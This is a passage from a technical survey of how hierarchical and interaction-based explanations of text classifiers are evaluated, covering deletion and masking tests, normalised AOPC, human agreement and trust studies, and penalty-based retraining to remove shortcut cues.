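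Their remedy is to train the classifier on masked text. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This made classifiers much more robust to masking and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes the same idea in its definition of faithfulness: an explanation must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, and training must have prepared the model for those changes. The ordinary BERT classifiers in the tests above would not meet the second condition.

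Retraining produces a different classifier, so someone who wants to explain a model already in use learns little from tests on the retrained one.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares each explanation with random sets of words, without changing the model. It keeps the 20% of words with the highest scores, removes the rest, and measures how much of the prediction remains. It then does the same with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserve less of the prediction than the explanation's words do. Random sets damage the text too, so an explanation can't get a high win rate merely because the model handles fragments badly.

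They run the test twice, once deleting the other words and once replacing them with words from other texts. In "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", keeping "gorgeous" and "seductive" beat 92% of the random sets with deletion and 68% with replacement. The difference was sometimes much larger, as for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI (a dataset similar to MNLI), where attention weights had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate, probably because deleting most of a long text damages it so much.

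Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that many explanations did no better than chance. On SST-2 with deletion, gradient-based scores had win rates between 40.5% and 56.0%. Over all the English datasets, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and scoring method fell below 50%. The study covered only word scores from attention and gradients, so its results don't apply directly to hierarchies, but they show why a raw AOPC needs a random baseline. HEDGE's results lack one, so they don't show whether LIME's AOPC of 0.134 on BERT was better than picking words at random.

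### Tests that resemble the method

If a test deletes one word, the resulting AOPC is that word's leave-one-out score. Ju and colleagues conclude in *Logic Traps* that such tests measure how similar two scoring methods are, and that researchers can determine which method scores best by choosing how to modify the text. They demonstrated this with BERT on SST-2, using leave-one-out, HEDGE and Marg. Marg averages over BERT's suggestions for replacing a word, much as OLM does. Higher scores are better in every row.

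| Test | Leave-one-out | HEDGE | Marg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the top words | 0.541 | 0.466 | 0.477 |
| Replace the top words with BERT's suggestions | 0.378 | 0.324 | 0.391 |
| Pad the unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.978 | 0.928 |

Each method performs best on the test most similar to its own scoring procedure. HEDGE, for example, scores a span by padding all the other words, so it does best when the test pads the unimportant words.

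Deletion tests suit someone who wants to know which words to delete to change a prediction, so Ju and colleagues seem to go too far in arguing that nobody should use these tests to rank methods. The circularity matters when researchers present the result as proof that a method is more faithful in general. The case for general faithfulness is stronger when a method wins under several kinds of modification, which is why Ju and colleagues used both padding and deletion in their hierarchy paper. Both are forms of erasure, however, and Ju and colleagues acknowledge that AOPC probably still favours methods like leave-one-out.

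Hase and colleagues took the circularity further by searching directly for the words that score best on the test. They gave every method the same amount of computation. Established methods such as LIME and integrated gradients did not consistently beat a baseline that tried random sets of words and kept the best. Only a more systematic search, which improves several candidate sets step by step, consistently beat it. If the test fully captured faithfulness, there would be little reason to use any method other than search.

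Another kind of test checks whether similar inputs get similar explanations, without erasing anything. Singh and colleagues ran one on images and found that ACD's hierarchies were largely robust to adversarial changes, small alterations designed to mislead a network. But when such a change misleads the network, the network is processing the image differently, so a faithful explanation arguably should change too.

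*Logic Traps* shows that this can happen in text even when the label stays the same. Ju and colleagues built a classifier that first selects some words and then predicts the label from those words alone, so the selected words are certain to be the basis of the prediction. They replaced about 10% of the words in each SST-2 review with similar ones, looking for versions that kept the label but changed the selection. For 31.8% of the reviews, they found a version whose selected words did not overlap with the original selection at all, even when synonyms counted as the same word.

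### Scores from different classifiers

An AOPC of 0.25 may be excellent for one classifier and poor for another. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that interactions are one reason. Their AOPC removes the inputs one at a time until none remain and averages the fall in output over all the steps. Consider two functions of four inputs, all of them on:

$$\begin{aligned}
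f_{\text{OR}} &= 0.7\,(x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \text{ OR } x_4)\\
f_{\text{AND}} &= 0.7\,(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \text{ AND } x_4)
\end{aligned}$$

Both functions start at 1. For the AND function, the best order removes $x_1$ and then $x_3$, giving cumulative falls of 0.7, 1, 1 and 1, for an average of 0.925. For the OR function, removing one input of a pair has no effect while the other remains, so the best order gives falls of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, for an average of 0.60. This is lower than the 0.65 that the worst order gives for the AND function, so a perfect ranking for OR scores below the worst ranking for AND.

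Edin and colleagues correct for this by locating each score between the lowest and highest values that any order could achieve for that classifier and text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

Trying every order is possible only for very short texts, so the limits are usually estimated with a beam search, which extends only the most promising orders. Keeping five orders at each step, the search took about a minute for a 100-word text with BERT. News articles from the AG News dataset required keeping 1,000 orders at each step.

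The limits varied widely among real classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. Normalising the scores often changed which classifier appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but rarely changed the ranking of methods for the same classifier. The comparisons between HEDGE and leave-one-out on one BERT model are therefore fairly safe from this objection, but claims that a new kind of classifier has more faithful explanations are not. Edin and colleagues list eleven studies that compared classifiers in this way, including the WIGRAPH paper, whose main evidence was a rise in AOPC.

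### Scoring the interactions themselves

Word scores also cannot always predict the effects of removing words, as the OR function shows. When both inputs of $x_1$ OR $x_2$ are 1, removing either one alone changes nothing, so each should score 0. Removing both lowers the output by 1, so the two scores should add up to 1. No pair of scores can meet both requirements, so a test that includes both will fail even the best word-level explanation, though an explanation that includes interactions can pass.

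Kang and colleagues tested SPEX with a suitable measure, the $R^2$ from the earlier comparison with LIME. It measures how well an explanation predicts the classifier's output on randomly masked copies of a text. For "not good" in classifier A, even the best possible word scores miss each of the four probabilities by 0.175, which gives an $R^2$ of only 0.63. Adding the interaction raises it to 1, so $R^2$ detects the missing interaction that AOPC did not detect. In classifier B, which has no interaction, word scores alone give an $R^2$ of 1.

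Butler and colleagues applied the same test to ProxySPEX, varying the number of model runs. A regression that scored words or sentences separately soon stopped improving, while ProxySPEX kept improving with more runs. This suggests that the regression's remaining errors came from interactions it couldn't represent, not from too few runs.

Both groups also adapted the removal test. Instead of removing the highest-scoring words one after another, they use the whole explanation to predict which set of $r$ words would change the output most, then remove that set:

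$$\text{Rem}(r) = \frac{|f(x) - f(x \setminus R)|}{|f(x)|}$$

where $R$ is the chosen set. This lets an explanation choose "dull" and "lifeless" together even if neither matters alone. Butler and colleagues found that ProxySPEX chose more influential sets than the separate-score regression on all four of their datasets. With the same number of runs, SPEX did so only on film reviews.

These tests still rely on masking, and $R^2$ masks much more text than AOPC, so the objection about unfamiliar text applies to it even more strongly. They also leave open how good the hierarchies are, because neither group tested HEDGE, ACD or the trees of Zhang and colleagues. A hierarchy would first need a rule for turning its span scores into predictions about masked text. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, come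 closer to a common test. They evaluate word scores, interactions between words and interactions between spans in one framework, and note that researchers had studied these only in isolation. Basu and Chakraborty object that the framework uses a fixed way of modifying the text, and their results show how easily a different choice can reverse a conclusion.

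## Tests with people: agreement, trust and practical use

People can judge whether an explanation makes sense, but a classifier's real reasons may not make sense. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) built a classifier whose reasons they knew in advance. They trained an LSTM on SST after inserting the word "text" into every positive training review and "video" into every negative one. The LSTM depended on the inserted words, and its accuracy on normal reviews was only 56.6%.

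Suppose this LSTM labels "a waste of good performance video" negative. A faithful explanation gives nearly all the importance to "video", which looks absurd. Most people would probably prefer a false explanation in which "waste" turns "good" negative, because it looks sensible.

Studies with people are still worth running, because a faithful explanation is useless if nobody can understand it. But papers use "human evaluation" to mean several different tests. Some compare importance scores with human ratings of sentiment. Others ask people to guess a classifier's output, say how much they trust the classifier, or make decisions with its help. A method can do well on one test and badly on another.

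### Agreement with human ratings

SST has a human sentiment rating for every phrase in its parse trees, and Jin and colleagues compared these ratings with each method's scores for the same phrases. They had trained the classifiers only on whole sentences. The table shows the correlations on SST-2. The last two columns compare scores for single words with the weights of a linear classifier.

| Method | BERT, phrases | LSTM, phrases | BERT, words | LSTM, words |
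|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| SCD | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| GradSHAP | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Direct feed | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Averages over real sentences | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Occlusion | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| ACD | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| CD | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.62 |

SOC clearly leads on BERT's phrases. On the LSTM's phrases, direct feed nearly ties with SOC and SCD, although it runs the classifier only once per phrase.

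GradSHAP's results show a weakness of the test. GradSHAP scores single words, and a phrase's score is presumably the sum of its words' scores, so the method can't represent the interaction in "not good". Yet it matches SCD on BERT and nearly matches it on the LSTM. In most phrases the sentiment of the words probably adds up fairly simply, so a method can do well overall while getting negated phrases wrong. Correlations for negated phrases alone would show much better whether a method captures interactions.

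A low correlation can also result from the classifier's errors. The LSTM classified about 82% of reviews correctly, and BERT about 92%. If the LSTM misinterprets a phrase, a faithful score for that phrase will differ from the human rating. SOC's lower correlation on the LSTM may therefore mean only that the LSTM interprets phrases less like people do.

The word columns compare each method's scores with the weights of a linear classifier, not with human judgement. Jin and colleagues reason that an accurate linear classifier's weights show how important each word is in general. The comparison is a fair check for gross errors, such as CD's correlation of 0.01 for BERT on the relation-finding task TACRED, where SOC reached 0.80. But a high correlation shows only that two classifiers associate similar words with each label. On Yelp reviews, averaging over real sentences that contain the word did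 best, with correlations of 0.91 for the LSTM and 0.73 for BERT. The same method does poorly on BERT's phrases in SST-2, because many long phrases occur in only one sentence.

### Guessing the predicted label

Chen and colleagues tested whether people could tell from an explanation what an LSTM classifier had predicted. The study used 100 film reviews from IMDB. Nine crowd workers saw the reviews, each with the top-scoring word or phrase from several methods. For each explanation, they guessed "positive" or "negative", or chose "N/A" if they couldn't tell. The table shows how often their guesses matched the LSTM's predictions.

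| Method | Guesses that matched |
|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.89 |
| LIME | 0.85 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.82 |
| Shapley values, by sampling | 0.78 |
| ACD | 0.68 |
| Shapley values, by KernelSHAP | 0.56 |

HEDGE's lead over LIME is small for a study of 100 reviews. The two rows for Shapley values give a better idea of how much these figures can vary. Both methods estimate the same quantity, yet their figures differ by 0.22, more than five times HEDGE's lead.

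Chen and colleagues limited every explanation to five words because HEDGE and ACD can pick very long spans. The study therefore compares short extracts, and the workers never saw a hierarchy, so it can't show whether seeing how phrases combine helps anyone.

The test also favours HEDGE's way of choosing phrases. In the sample question, the review is "Not a bad movie at all!", and the marked answers are "negative" for the extract "bad movie" and "positive" for "not a bad", so workers were meant to judge the extract by itself. HEDGE's top phrase is one that the classifier confidently gives the predicted label without any context. Such a phrase will usually suggest the same label to a person, whether or not it was decisive in the full review. A method that printed "terrible film" beside every negative prediction would score even higher. For the LSTM that relied on "video", workers shown a faithful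 explanation could only answer "N/A".

With HEDGE's explanations of other classifiers, the share of matching guesses fell to 0.84 for a CNN and 0.75 for BERT. Chen and colleagues suggest a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. BERT's listed accuracy in this study is 97%, so workers who judged the full review instead of the extract could have matched BERT nearly every time. The LSTM's accuracy is 87%, so the same strategy would have matched its predictions about as often as guessing from HEDGE's extracts did. For BERT, then, people guessed worse from the explanations than they would have from the reviews alone. One likely reason is that BERT uses more context than five words can show.

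Studies like this are slow, so some researchers replace the people with a trained model. Sun and colleagues train one model to imitate a classifier's outputs from the text plus an explanation, and another from the text alone. The difference in their success measures how much the explanation helps. For BERT and BART, a related transformer, explanations that link spans in two texts helped more than scores for words or pairs of words. Sun argues that automated tests are needed because new methods appear so quickly. But the first model also receives explanations during testing, and the choice of highlighted words may reveal the label through hints that a model can learn to use even if a person would not notice them.

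### Choosing the more accurate classifier

An explanation could also help someone decide which of two classifiers to use. Singh and colleagues tested this with eleven graduate students who had taken a machine learning class. They made a worse copy of their SST classifier by shuffling a quarter of its weights, which lowered its accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. The students saw explanations of both classifiers' predictions for two sentences and chose the classifier they thought was more accurate. Each classifier was right about only one of the two sentences, so the students couldn't choose by counting correct predictions.

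For the film reviews, students did better than guessing with ACD and CD, but not with integrated gradients or occlusion. ACD's advantage over those two methods was statistically significant, but its advantage over CD was not. ACD is CD with a hierarchy added, so the comparison with CD matters most for judging hierarchies. The result supports CD's scores but gives no clear sign that arranging them in levels helped.

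The study is also very small. Each student answered three questions about reviews for each method, which makes 33 answers per method, all about the same three sets of sentences. With 33 independent answers, chance alone would typically move a score near 50% by about nine percentage points. A different three sets of sentences might also give different results.

Singh and colleagues ran the same test on photographs from ImageNet. ACD was the only method that beat guessing, but its lead over the other methods was not quite significant, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.15. On handwritten digits, all the methods performed similarly.

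Shuffled weights are an unusual fault because they damage a network at random. The network's explanations may therefore look disordered. A real competing model is more likely to be worse because it has learned a coincidental pattern, as the LSTM did with "video". Explanations could be more useful there, since a single strange word can reveal the problem, but this study didn't test that.

### Whether more trust is better

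In the second half of their study, Singh and colleagues showed the students four explanations of the same prediction and asked them to rank these by how much each made them trust the model. ACD ranked significantly higher than CD, integrated gradients and occlusion for both film reviews and photographs.

Jin and colleagues used the same procedure. For BERT on SST-2, they drew each method's scores on the same parse trees, so the comparison tests the scores and not the choice of word groups. People ranked SOC significantly above ACD and GradSHAP. For an LSTM on TACRED, people ranked SCD significantly above CD and direct feed. They don't report the number of participants.

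Higher trust in a classifier is good only when it is warranted. Singh and colleagues used only correct predictions in the ranking task, and told the students that the explanations came from "the good model". More trust is always appropriate under those conditions, so the study can't detect an explanation that also makes people trust wrong predictions. A persuasive explanation unrelated to the classifier could have ranked first.

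Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 reviews as positive or negative and gets 860 right. A user who accepts every label is right 860 times. With explanations, the user might reject 60 of the 140 wrong labels and 20 of the correct ones, and would then be right 860 + 60 − 20 = 900 times, even though the explanations lowered trust overall. The ACD diagram of the "great ensemble cast" review could be useful in this way because it shows a classifier ignoring an obvious complaint.

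A better study therefore includes wrong predictions and asks people to spot them. *XAM* (2025) does this for authorship attribution, the task of deciding which of several people wrote a text. Participants said whether they thought the model was right and how confident they were. Each participant saw three correct predictions and two wrong ones for each of two explanation tools. *XAM* argues that explanations of wrong predictions ought to make less sense to people, which is a more demanding standard than trust. But the study had only three participants, so it collected just six judgements of wrong predictions for each tool.

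### Whether people make better decisions

An explanation can improve a decision only if it gives people information they couldn't work out for themselves. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses this idea to reanalyse two controlled experiments in which people made decisions with help from AI. It estimates how much useful information the explanations contained, and how much of that information would add to what people could already do.

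In one experiment, people tried to detect deceptive texts, which is hard to do unaided. The explanations contained information that could complement people's own judgement, and all three kinds reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people classified the sentiment of reviews. The explanations still contained information about the right answer, but almost none of it added to what people could get from reading the review. The analysis would have predicted that explanations wouldn't help with this task.

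The heavy use of film reviews is a problem for research on hierarchical explanations. Reviews make convenient examples because any reader can see whether "not a bad film" is praise, but that also means readers rarely need a diagram to classify one. If hierarchies do help people make decisions, the benefit should be easier to find in tasks like detecting deception. None of the studies of HEDGE, ACD or SOC described here tested such a task.

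### Letting people choose the spans

People may want to decide for themselves which words in a long text belong together. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets them do this. The user divides a prompt into words, sentences or any other segments. The tool then estimates a Shapley value for each segment by deleting segments and getting ten new answers from a language model each time. It also shows how quickly the answer changes as segments are deleted, so users can check whether their grouping gives a faithful explanation.

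In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer. The restaurant's only dish was steak tartare, and the customer didn't want raw meat. Scores for whole sentences picked out the two relevant sentences, with a fidelity score of 0.77. When the user separated phrases such as "signature and only dish", fidelity rose to 0.96. Boyle and colleagues say this let the user confirm that the model had reasoned correctly, which slightly overstates the result. The phrase scores show that all the relevant phrases mattered, but the correct reasoning depends on combining them, and separate scores don't measure the combination.

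Ten people used the tool in a study, six of them with experience in machine learning. Both groups found it helpful for understanding the language model. The experienced users rated its helpfulness 5.8 out of 7 on average, and the other four rated it 6.3. But those four found the tool much harder to use, rating its ease of use 3.0, compared with 5.0 from the experienced users.

Four experts then compared some of the resulting explanations with those of two automatic methods, MExGen and PartitionSHAP. They found the human-made explanation most helpful in 64% of comparisons, MExGen's in 28% and PartitionSHAP's in 8%. MExGen starts with large units such as paragraphs and divides only the highest-scoring one further. Boyle and colleagues suggest that the automatic methods' explanations were chosen less often because these methods often group words in ways that make little sense to people.

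The experts judged how well each explanation informed them about the model's reasoning, but the study didn't check whether they had understood that reasoning correctly. People who choose their own segments may also choose ones that fit what they already believe. The fidelity score offers some protection against this, since a grouping that hides the model's real reasons should tend to score badly.

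### How people link two texts

Sentiment ratings show what people think a phrase means, but not which phrases they combine to reach a conclusion. Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) collected direct evidence of these combinations in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*. They used examples from two datasets, SNLI and FEVER, whose tasks involve comparing texts. The SNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the FEVER task is to check a claim against evidence.

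Three professional annotators worked on each of 7,071 examples. They marked a span in one text, linked it to a span in the other, and labelled the link. For "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", they would link "two women" with "two men" and "are running" with "are walking", both as opposites. Other links joined spans with the same meaning, or a general term with a more specific one. The annotators first marked the longest meaningful spans and then, where possible, shorter ones inside them, such as "women" and "men".

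The table shows how many annotators made each link. Two links count as the same if their spans share at least one word in each text.

| Links | All three | Two | Only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, longer spans | 65% | 24% | 11% |
| SNLI, shorter spans | 20% | 36% | 45% |
| FEVER, longer spans | 68% | 15% | 17% |
| FEVER, shorter spans | 33% | 22% | 44% |

People agree fairly well on longer links but much less on shorter ones. But if the spans have to match exactly, all three annotators agree on only 24% of the longer links in SNLI. Ray Choudhury and colleagues see many of the differences as complementary reasons for the same answer, which seems right. An explanation can therefore disagree with one person's links and still match another's, so a single annotator is a poor standard for judging a method.

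When all three annotators had made a link, they usually gave it the same label. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.69 to 0.92. Part of this agreement comes from the instructions, because annotators knew the correct answer for each example and could link opposites only when the two texts contradicted each other.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues then tested whether six BERT-family models relied on the same spans. They removed the linked spans and measured how much the predicted label's probability fell per word removed. For comparison, they also removed pairs of random phrases and pairs of one annotator-chosen span and one random span.

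For the shorter spans, removing the links that people would consider relevant always did more damage than removing random pairs, and did more damage than removing the half-random pairs in five of the six combinations of dataset and label. The models also depended more on links that all three annotators had made. For the longer spans in FEVER, however, random phrases mostly mattered more, perhaps because the annotated spans contained many unnecessary words.

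This is good evidence that the models and the annotators rely on many of the same words, but weaker evidence that they combine those words in the same way. If "women" and "men" each affected the prediction separately, removing both would still change it a lot.

Researchers can also use the annotations to check whether explanations that agree with people are more faithful to the model. Sun and colleagues found that explanations made of linked spans agreed with human annotations better than word scores did. But word scores were better at finding everything the model needed, because removing the words they chose changed the prediction more often. Keeping only the chosen words preserved the prediction more often with linked spans, so neither kind of explanation was more faithful on both tests.

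### Training a classifier to ignore a word

Developers can also use explanations more directly, to correct a classifier. If an explanation shows that the classifier relies on the wrong words, they can retrain it with a penalty on those words' scores. This also tests the explanation method, because penalising the scores should not improve predictions on new text if the scores have nothing to do with how the classifier works.

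Rieger and colleagues do this with CD. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), adds a second term to the usual training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_{S} \bigl\lVert \beta(S) - t_S \bigr\rVert_1$$

Here $\beta(S)$ is the CD score of a group of words $S$, converted to probabilities, $t_S$ is the score the developer wants it to have, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. CD calculates its scores in the same pass as the prediction, so training needs little extra memory. Penalties on gradient-based scores require the gradient of a gradient, which takes more memory and computation.

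CDEP was tested on three altered versions of SST. In each version, a pair of words revealed the label during training but not during testing.

| Words that revealed the label | Ordinary LSTM | LSTM with CDEP |
|---|---|---|
| "text" or "video" | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| "the" or "a" | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "she" or "he" | 64.2% | 78.0% |

The last row covers only test sentences that contain one of the pronouns. The improvements are large and occur on reviews where the false cue does not help, so they are much better evidence for CD's scores than a trust ranking is. However, CDEP did not fully remove the false cue's effect. The same LSTM code reached 86.2% in the ACD paper when trained on normal reviews.

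The test is also easy in an important respect, because Rieger and colleagues planted the cues themselves and so knew which words to penalise. They warn that incorrect targets will produce an incorrect and biased model. For example, a developer who mistook "not" for a coincidental cue could train a classifier to ignore negation.

CD may not be the best basis for such a penalty. On photographs of skin lesions, Rieger and colleagues found that CDEP improved the classifier slightly, while a penalty on gradients made it much worse. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) compared the two on a similar set of photographs and found no benefit from CDEP. It also tested them on clothing images with a false cue in each picture, where the gradient penalty raised accuracy from 58.3% to 89.4% and CDEP only to 76.7%. Part of the disagreement may arise because Rieger and colleagues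 had to use small batches for the gradient penalty, which needed a lot of memory. Neither paper compared the two penalties on text.

Kennedy and colleagues studied how hate speech classifiers react to the names of groups, a bias they had not planted. They took 25 group names from the most heavily weighted words in a linear classifier and used SOC to confirm that BERT had the same bias. After they trained BERT with the SOC penalty described earlier, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in SOC's ranking of words that signal hate, and words like "poisoned" and "blamed" rose. The fall is unsurprising because the penalty acts on the same scores, so the independent evidence is the accuracy on news articles.

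Kennedy and colleagues also tried deleting the 25 names from every text. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiments, largely with the original code. The table shows how each approach changed the results of ordinary BERT, in percentage points. F1 measures how well the model detects hate speech, and "news" is its accuracy on news articles.

| Dataset and approach | F1, original | F1, repeated | News, original | News, repeated |
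|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, names deleted | −4.5 | −2.3 | +12.0 | +13.9 |
| Gab, occlusion penalty | −3.8 | −3.7 | +11.6 | +19.8 |
| Gab, SOC penalty (α = 0.1) | +1.6 | +4.1 | +5.4 | +4.1 |
| Stormfront, names deleted | −0.8 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +1.7 |
| Stormfront, occlusion penalty | −1.6 | −1.3 | +3.1 | +0.7 |
| Stormfront, SOC penalty (α = 1.0) | −0.5 | +0.4 | +3.1 | −1.0 |

The repeated experiments showed the same pattern on Gab, although ordinary BERT scored seven to eight points lower in them. Deleting the names or penalising their occlusion scores greatly reduces false alarms on news articles, but the classifier then misses more hate speech or flags more harmless posts on Gab. The SOC penalty reduces false alarms less, but it doesn't increase these errors on Gab. In the repeated Stormfront experiments, the SOC penalty no longer reduced false alarms on news articles. Most of the Stormfront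 differences, and the F1 gains on Gab, are no larger than the variation between training runs.

Purohit and colleagues added a third dataset, from Twitter, where F1 rose from 51.6 to 66.4 with the SOC penalty and to 69.1 with the simpler occlusion penalty. The occlusion penalty's slightly better result weakens the case for SOC's extra sampling. In the original experiments, one pass through the training data took about 5 minutes for ordinary BERT, 13 with the occlusion penalty and 19 with the SOC penalty.

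All these penalties on text apply to single words. CDEP can also penalise interactions, but Rieger and colleagues did this only with images and with data about criminal defendants. Kennedy and colleagues used their hierarchical diagrams to illustrate corrected mistakes, not to choose what to penalise. Lowering the scores of group names also doesn't teach a classifier to connect words or sentences, which it must do to recognise some hate speech. For example, Kennedy and colleagues describe a hateful post that reports an insult to several countries in one sentence and calls it the truth in the next.
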